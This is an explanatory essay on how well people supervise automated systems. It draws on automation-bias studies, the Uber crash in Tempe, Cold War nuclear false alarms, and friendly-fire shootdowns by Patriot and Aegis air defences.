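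Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect. But they also spent a larger share of the time without typing, which fits the idea that they had stopped to read and think.

A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed the test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied a lot in difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for that.

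*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on this subject use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI in real work. A programmer whose own product will fail if they miss an error may check more carefully than a laboratory volunteer, but the volunteer knows that somebody is watching and has only an hour or two to get bored.

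### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

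The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
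| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alarm | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to turn the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system had detected Herzberg early enough, but whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings.

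Uber built in the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms that would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the system could check the danger or the operator could take over. But the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Even if it had, the operator would have had only one second, well below the average takeover time in the driving studies. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely. By then it couldn't, so the car only began to slow down. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking as hard as the system allowed when it was 1.2 seconds from impact, and the brakes had taken full effect at once, it would have hit Herzberg at less than 20 mph instead of 39.

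The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. That estimate seems cautious, because the Volvo could brake hard enough to stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, a distance it would otherwise cover in a little over a second. The operator looked up about one second before impact and still had to recognise the danger and move a foot to the brake, so it was too late to stop by either figure.

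The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. She chose to watch the programme, so her attention didn't simply fade, but long experience of uneventful trips may have made watching it seem safe.

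Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert because it was handing back control, and the same operator took control three seconds later. So she could respond when the car warned her. A three-second response would have been fast enough if the warning had come when the radar first detected Herzberg, but much too slow if it had come when the system first predicted a collision.

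Uber had removed other protections. The Volvo came with automatic emergency brakes, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The brakes prevented a collision in 17 of them, without any action by the driver, and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn before the crash, when it left one person to do both jobs. It also rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

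### What makes supervisors better

Shorter shifts help. When Mackworth let two people take turns at the clock, half an hour at a time, their performance hardly declined. More frequent signals should help too, which is one reason airport X-ray machines sometimes insert fake images of weapons into scans of real bags. This would be harder to do for drivers, because they might swerve to avoid a fake pedestrian.

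Giving people part of the work keeps them more involved, but it lowers everyday performance. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested 30 people on various ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. People performed best in normal conditions when the computer carried out the actions. But when the computer failed, people recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. A machine's owner sees the lower performance every day, but sees the benefit of keeping people active only when something fails.

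Skitka and her colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed when the computer gave no alert. A wrong instruction at least gives people something to check, which may explain the difference. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. After Tempe, Uber went back to two people per car, but it also installed a camera that alerted the operator in the car and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The camera may have been the more important change.

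Better alerts can save most of the time a person needs to notice a fault. In Zhang and colleagues' review, drivers took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a signal they could only see. But an alert only helps if the machine detects the fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes supervision as searching for signals of trouble, which becomes harder when the signals are hidden, late or scattered across several systems, as they were for the staff watching Knight Capital's monitoring screen. Too many alerts are also a problem, as with Citigroup's 711 warnings.

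People do catch machine errors when they have time and information that doesn't depend on the machine. In Kahn and colleagues' study, most people who received wrong AI advice kept their own answer. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, had reasons of his own to doubt it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several AI systems that performed better when a person could review and steer their work than when they ran alone. These supervisors could also stop and think without making things worse, unlike the operator of a car at 44 mph or a Patriot missile crew.

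### The moral crumple zone

When a supervisor fails to stop a machine, people tend to blame the supervisor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

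One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Many people blamed the operators for misreading the situation, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety practices as contributing to it. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator was also breaking a rule she knew. In a pure case, she would have been watching the road, and Herzberg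 would have become visible only one second before impact.

But the NTSB also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had made one person's attention the main protection against a fault in its system. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the following year they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

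## How close have false alarms come to a nuclear launch?

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have a harder version of the job that Mackworth's volunteers did at the clock, because the signal they are waiting for has never come, though many false ones have. In the best-known false alarms, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, people had only minutes to work out that nobody was attacking, and they did so each time. Historians disagree about whether this was due more to good safeguards or good luck.

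### Where the half hour goes

A good part of a land-based missile's half-hour flight passes before a president hears about it. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, a US satellite detects the hot exhaust about a minute after a Russian launch. A warning team in Colorado then has three minutes to decide whether the missile is real, according to Ideastream Public Media (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Pentagon then needs a few seconds to check the president's identity code and a couple of minutes to send the order, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

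1 (detection) + 3 (assessment) + 10 (decision) + 2 (order) = 16 minutes

In the other 14 minutes, officials have to get the president and the military commanders on the line, launch crews have to check and carry out the order, and the missiles have to leave their silos before the enemy's warheads land.

One US warning system of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' notice of a launch from a submarine near the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A three-minute assessment could therefore use up all the available time. Until officials know that an alarm is false, they have to work to the same deadline as in a real attack.

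Only the president can order a launch, and NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, notes that nobody can cancel the order if the alarm proves false. A mistake with bombers is easier to reverse, because their crews can start their engines, or even take off, and still come back.

A president does not have to launch on warning. The Congressional Research Service points out that, with submarines at sea, the president could delay the response. But the United States has kept the option of launching early since the Cold War, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

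### Thousands of warnings, four of them serious

Most warnings never reach a president. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like the heat of a rocket engine to a satellite. If engineers made the system less sensitive, it might miss a real launch, so officers spend much of their time ruling out false alarms. In 1980 they did this in telephone conferences between four command posts, bringing in more senior people as the threat looked more serious. US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system that year. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted the conferences held from January 1979 to June 1980.

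| Type of conference | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

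Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Computers produced the other two alarms when there was no object to detect.

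### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian warning centre inside a Colorado mountain, showed a mass missile attack. The National Security Archive gives the number as 1,400 missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The screens were showing test data designed to look like a full-scale Soviet attack.

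The fullest account is the secret explanation that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote for President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as NORAD's analysis, and within a minute officers there saw that the two did not match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites, which were working normally, showed no launches, and the radars detected no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

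By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the command post without the president. Accounts of the nuclear forces conflict. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) gives the same account. Brown told Carter in a secret memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had the records and was writing privately to someone who could check his account. But the memo ends with reassuring points to make to Congress and the press, so it is not a neutral source.

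After four months of tests, NORAD's commander reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). Many retellings, including Wright's, instead blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. The test centre set up after the alarm cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

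### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months later a chip worth 46 cents caused a longer alarm. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* pieces together the events of 3 June from declassified documents, whose times differ slightly. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) gives roughly this sequence, in Eastern time:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
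| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
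| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its own alert a minute later |

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own screens took their data by another route, so its staff saw nothing wrong. They also had no display of what they were sending out. (Knight Capital would later have much the same blind spot with its router.)

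The officers had good reason to doubt the alarm. The sensors showed nothing, and the missile counts did not fit the pattern of an attack and differed between command posts. At one point a display showed 220 missiles as having already landed, which people in the Pentagon could check for themselves. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the duty officers had realised from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

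Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than a land-based missile takes to arrive. Hart and Goldwater explained that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference set off precautions of its own, and an aircraft took off as a result. The 2023 reconstruction argues that the officers could have stopped much earlier, and that their checklists had no entry for distrusting the machine.

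On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. A software change meant to catch it did not work. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to call off the alert, although the duty officers' conference had ended after four minutes.

SAC started its bombers' engines on any sign of attack because the planes would have had only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, and crews could easily shut the engines down again. But the Soviet Union might have noticed the preparations and begun its own. When journalists asked whether two warning systems could set each other off in this way, a US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

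NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and gave its staff a display showing what they sent. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. In 1985 the GAO found that false events were still occurring at NORAD.

### A telephone call at three in the morning

A false alarm almost reached President Carter, according to Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. In his account, an aide, William Odom, called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were coming. In a second call the number was 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to ring Carter, Odom called again to say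 that other warning systems showed no launches.

The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, as Gates did, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because that alarm began at 2:25 a.m., its numbers rose from 200 to 2,020, and Odom wrote on 3 June that he had monitored the conference call the night before. If so, Brzezinski was preparing to recommend a nuclear strike at about the time when officers at the command posts had already decided that their screens were wrong. News of their doubts apparently took longer to reach the White House than the alarm did. Gates told the story second-hand and years later, though, so the detail of the single minute may partly come from retelling.

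### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected the United States launching a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said that he took about five minutes to decide the alarm was probably false, and that he told his superiors so.

Petrov could not be sure whether the alarm was real. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but American missiles would not have been in range yet. It mattered more that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles and knew the satellite system was new and not well tested. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, attributes the signals to unusual sunlight on clouds and concludes that Petrov saved the world from nuclear escalation.

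The mistake came at a dangerous time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike, though to varying degrees, and that the KGB had made detecting preparations for one its main objective. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret 1990 US review concluded the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

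Sceptics accept that Petrov made the right call but doubt that it prevented a war. The computer passed the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels of command stood between Petrov's unit and a decision. More importantly, Soviet plans did not provide for launch on warning. The forces were built to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and even the faster option the military was developing required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first. On this view, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, also treats the story with caution, although it has been popular in the Western media since the 1990s.

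This is a strong objection to the popular version, but it shows only what the plans were, not what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. It is unknown how much they needed the early reason for calm that his report gave them.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar crew saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway and drop its stages, much as an American submarine missile would. A single missile might have been meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger strike. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear command system, according to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to the military commanders, for the first time.

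The rocket carried instruments for studying the northern lights. Bruce Blair and two colleagues wrote in 1997 that Russian officers took about eight minutes to establish that it was heading out to sea, a few minutes before the deadline for a response. No evidence has emerged that Yeltsin considered launching, and some Russians suspected him of playing up the episode to distract from the war in Chechnya.

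The radar had worked correctly. In 1979 and 1980, people could expose the error by checking a second sensor, but this time a satellite would only have confirmed that someone had launched a rocket. Norway had written to Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the news had not reached the radar crew.

### What an alarm tells an officer

Petrov's reasoning and the lost letter both involve information that did not come from the sensors. A short calculation, using only invented inputs, shows how much such information can matter.

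Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million in quiet times and one in a thousand in a crisis. In both cases, the warning system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand.

chance that an alarm is real = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

| In a million days | Quiet times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 0.99 | 990 |
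| False alarms | 1,000 | 999 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2 |

In quiet times, when an attack is very unlikely, an officer with a 99% reliable detector should still be almost certain that an alarm is false, but in a crisis the same alarm is about as likely to be real as false. The officer has to judge how likely an attack is from diplomats, spies, newspapers and whether anybody has a reason to attack, because no instrument can measure it.

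A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose a radar would also catch 99% of attacks, the missiles should be in view by now, and the radar shows nothing. In the crisis, the chance of an attack falls from one in two to about one in a hundred. But a radar showing nothing is weak evidence before the missiles could have come into range, which was Petrov's difficulty, and waiting until then uses up the time left to decide.

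If engineers cut false alarms to one day in ten thousand, there will be a tenth as many occasions for a mistake. But an alarm in the crisis will then be real about 91% of the time, so people will find the remaining false alarms much harder to disbelieve.

Crises make false alarms dangerous in other ways too. Both sides move forces and put them on alert, which gives sensors more to detect and officers more to misread. Leaders who already expect an attack may also demand less proof. Wright thinks low tension in November 1979 helped people doubt the alarm. The June alarms are a partial counterexample, because officers doubted their screens even though relations had become much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. However, those officers had contradictory sensor data, which officers may not have in a future false alarm.

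Even with a 50% chance that an attack was real, a president would have to weigh the consequences of each possible mistake. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, while waiting during a real attack would give up part of the arsenal. Wright calculated in 2015 that if the United States lost all 450 of its land-based missiles, it would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines. Supporters of launch on warning reply that being able to launch early deters an attack, because the enemy cannot hope to destroy the missiles on the ground.

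### Did the safeguards work?

Brown and the two senators thought so. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, saying that people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. The GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", but a diplomatic crisis could well have followed without anyone coming near a launch. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained privately to Carter of "a tremendous danger".

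Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, observe that accidents have often raised tensions but have not led to escalation, and that nuclear powers spend vast sums to prevent it. The American records support this view. Officers checked independent data within a minute or two and trusted it over the alarming display.

The political scientist Scott Sagan reads the same records as a history of failing safeguards. The warning network was supposed to prevent mistakes but caused these ones, and the line-checking message that spread the June error was a precaution. Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or come at a worse political moment. The Soviet test launches of March 1980 came about midway between the two American computer alarms. Sagan also complains that officials blamed a cheap chip or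 a wrong tape instead of the organisation that had let such a small fault spread so far. Blair, a former missile launch officer, worried more about policy. He thought that planning to launch under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting until an attack was confirmed.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The evidence that nobody was about to launch in June 1980 is good, except perhaps for Brzezinski's telephone calls. It is a weaker guide to the next alarm, which may combine faults differently. Officials also worried about missing a real attack. Brown wanted to ensure that repeated false alarms would not lead people to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the crews could have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data.

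The record of false alarms ending harmlessly is weaker evidence that people handle them well than it looks. Even if each of the four best-known alarms had a one-in-five chance of ending in a launch, which is surely too high, there would still be about a 41% chance that all four ended harmlessly. And if one had led to nuclear war, there might be no historians left to study it, so anyone able to study these cases will find that people mostly got them right.

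The list is also incomplete. The United States has declassified minute-by-minute records of its false alarms, but the Soviet one of September 1983 is known largely from Petrov's recollections. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have published almost nothing about any false alarms of their own.

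## Can automated weapons fire, or escalate, before anyone can stop them?

The strongest case for weapons that fire without human approval is defending a warship against an incoming missile, because the crew may have only seconds to respond and the missile will hit the ship if they wait. The officers who handled the nuclear false alarms, by contrast, had minutes to check them, and waiting did no harm because no missiles were coming.

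A missile flying just above the waves stays hidden below the horizon until it is roughly 25 kilometres from the ship. At a little under the speed of sound, it arrives about 80 seconds later, and at twice the speed of sound, in under 40. As a last defence, many ships carry an automatic gun that is effective within about a mile. The slower missile crosses that mile in five or six seconds and the faster one in less than three, so an officer who had to approve each burst would approve most of them too late. Bases under rocket or mortar fire have a similar problem, since a shell fired from a few miles away lands within a minute.

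A mass attack is harder still. Suppose eight missiles arrive over 40 seconds and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only four shots, so four missiles get through, however good the ship's interceptors are. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, is pessimistic about automated weapons in general. But he accepts in *Patriot Wars* that a mass missile attack clearly requires a high level of automation. Operators who trust the machine too little and insist on checking everything could also lose the battle.

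Another argument for automation, besides speed, is that weapons may lose contact with their operators. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons there because jamming could make communication with them impossible. A weapon that needs human approval to fire could not receive it over a jammed link.

Shooting down a missile usually kills nobody, but the harm is irreversible when the machine or its crew mistakes an aircraft carrying people for a missile or an enemy fighter and shoots it down.

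### How a missile defence decides what to shoot

Patriot, which the US Army has used since 1984, defends an area against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them by their flight path and other characteristics. Patriot also sends a coded radio signal, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The crew sees the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

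In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator approves, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a human is on the loop only if the crew has time to notice a mistake. In both modes, an operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war people would tolerate a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets fly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time to manage each shot by hand, so crews switched to it. The Army was very pleased with the results, but Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that it was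 heading for trouble.

An attack leaves little time to think, so people have to do most of their thinking beforehand. They decide what counts as a missile, which kinds of target the automatic mode covers and whether the launchers are ready to fire. Crews of American warships with Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles, can write similar rules about the speed, height and direction of targets. They also have a switch that blocks all firing. These settings are an attempt to do what Wiener wanted, which was for people to be sure of a machine's purpose before they started it. If the settings are wrong, the crew may find out only after the system has fired.

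### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight certain successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

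Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery (a Patriot unit with its own radar and launchers) lacked the codes for a second, simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

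The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting a few more seconds might have saved two lives, but it might have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile. American investigators found no negligence, and the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that nobody was charged or disciplined.

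The computer made the first mistake and people decided to fire, but the main fault was in how the two were set up to work together. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges they could check against the computer's advice. This crew had only the unanswered IFF call, which supported the same wrong conclusion.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before each shot. They told crews to leave the computers in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the computers were in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire, and the first available launcher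 fired. The interceptor's own radar, used for the last part of its flight, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

Hawley gives no exact time for this decision, but considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for direct human control. The machine was more to blame than in the Tornado case, because it reported a missile that didn't exist. The officer then unknowingly removed the last safeguard, much as Knight Capital's staff spread a fault to seven more servers while trying to repair it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the crews did what the Army trained them to do.

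Patriot worked very well against missiles but was dangerous to friendly aircraft, partly because there were so few missiles and so many friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because it had just nine missiles to shoot at, those two aircraft made up 18% of its eleven targets. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%.

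The Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion, though it gave no percentages. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skill needed to track everything else in the sky.

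The Air Force's immediate response was to bar Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get that permission. Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, but luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

### Two airliners and a human decision

In each of the two worst cases, people rather than an automated system fired at an airliner. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

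The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code. But the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was speeding up and descending towards the ship. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. The captain fired two missiles, and all 290 people on board died.

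The inquiry concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously made the data fit that expectation. The crew was therefore mainly at fault, but the display made it hard to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, because it showed height as a number on a small separate screen and an operator had to compare several readings. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as case studies of how flaws in buying and developing military software contribute to accidents.

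An automatic mode might not have saved the airliner, because a system instructed to shoot at anything that approached without a friendly military code would also have fired. But the captain had time to have someone read the altitude again, and a slower, calmer check would probably have prevented the mistake.

The operator who shot down Ukraine International flight 752 had much less time. On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, air defence crews around Tehran were expecting retaliation. Iran's accident investigators reported that one crew had moved its short-range missile launcher without realigning it properly, leaving an error of more than 100 degrees. The airliner, which had just left Tehran's main airport, therefore seemed to be approaching the capital.

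The operator tried to report the target, but the message didn't reach the command centre. About 20 seconds later, having received no reply, the operator fired without the permission the rules required. A second missile followed within about half a minute. All 176 people on board died. A commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Canada, which had many citizens and residents on board, criticised the Iranian account as incomplete, so the details are somewhat uncertain.

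If the account is right, the display was wrong because people had set the launcher up badly. The link to headquarters then failed, and the operator broke a rule. The arrangement was mainly at fault, as with the Tornado, though this operator bears more of the blame than the Patriot crew, who followed their rules. The authorities had also left the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack.

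Both cases are evidence against haste at least as much as against automation. In the case of flight 752, the rules required the operator to get approval from someone further away, who might have known about the airliner. This safeguard depended on a working link and an operator willing to wait for an answer. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines both cases and the Patriot shootdowns as problems in how people and machines work together.

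### The Gettysburg and the Iran war

The US Navy made a similar mistake in the early hours of 22 December 2024, while Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking its ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg thought two American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier were anti-ship missiles, and fired at them. One of the cruiser's missiles hit the first jet just after its two crew members ejected, and another passed a plane's length or two behind the second.

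The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing, but The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. People on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The investigation held the captain responsible because the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available.

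People could have acted sooner once they knew of the mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so by then it was too late to stop either one. An order in the first few seconds might have prevented the second shot.

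Better software might have prevented the shootdown. Navy officials said that other ships had the same IFF problem, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

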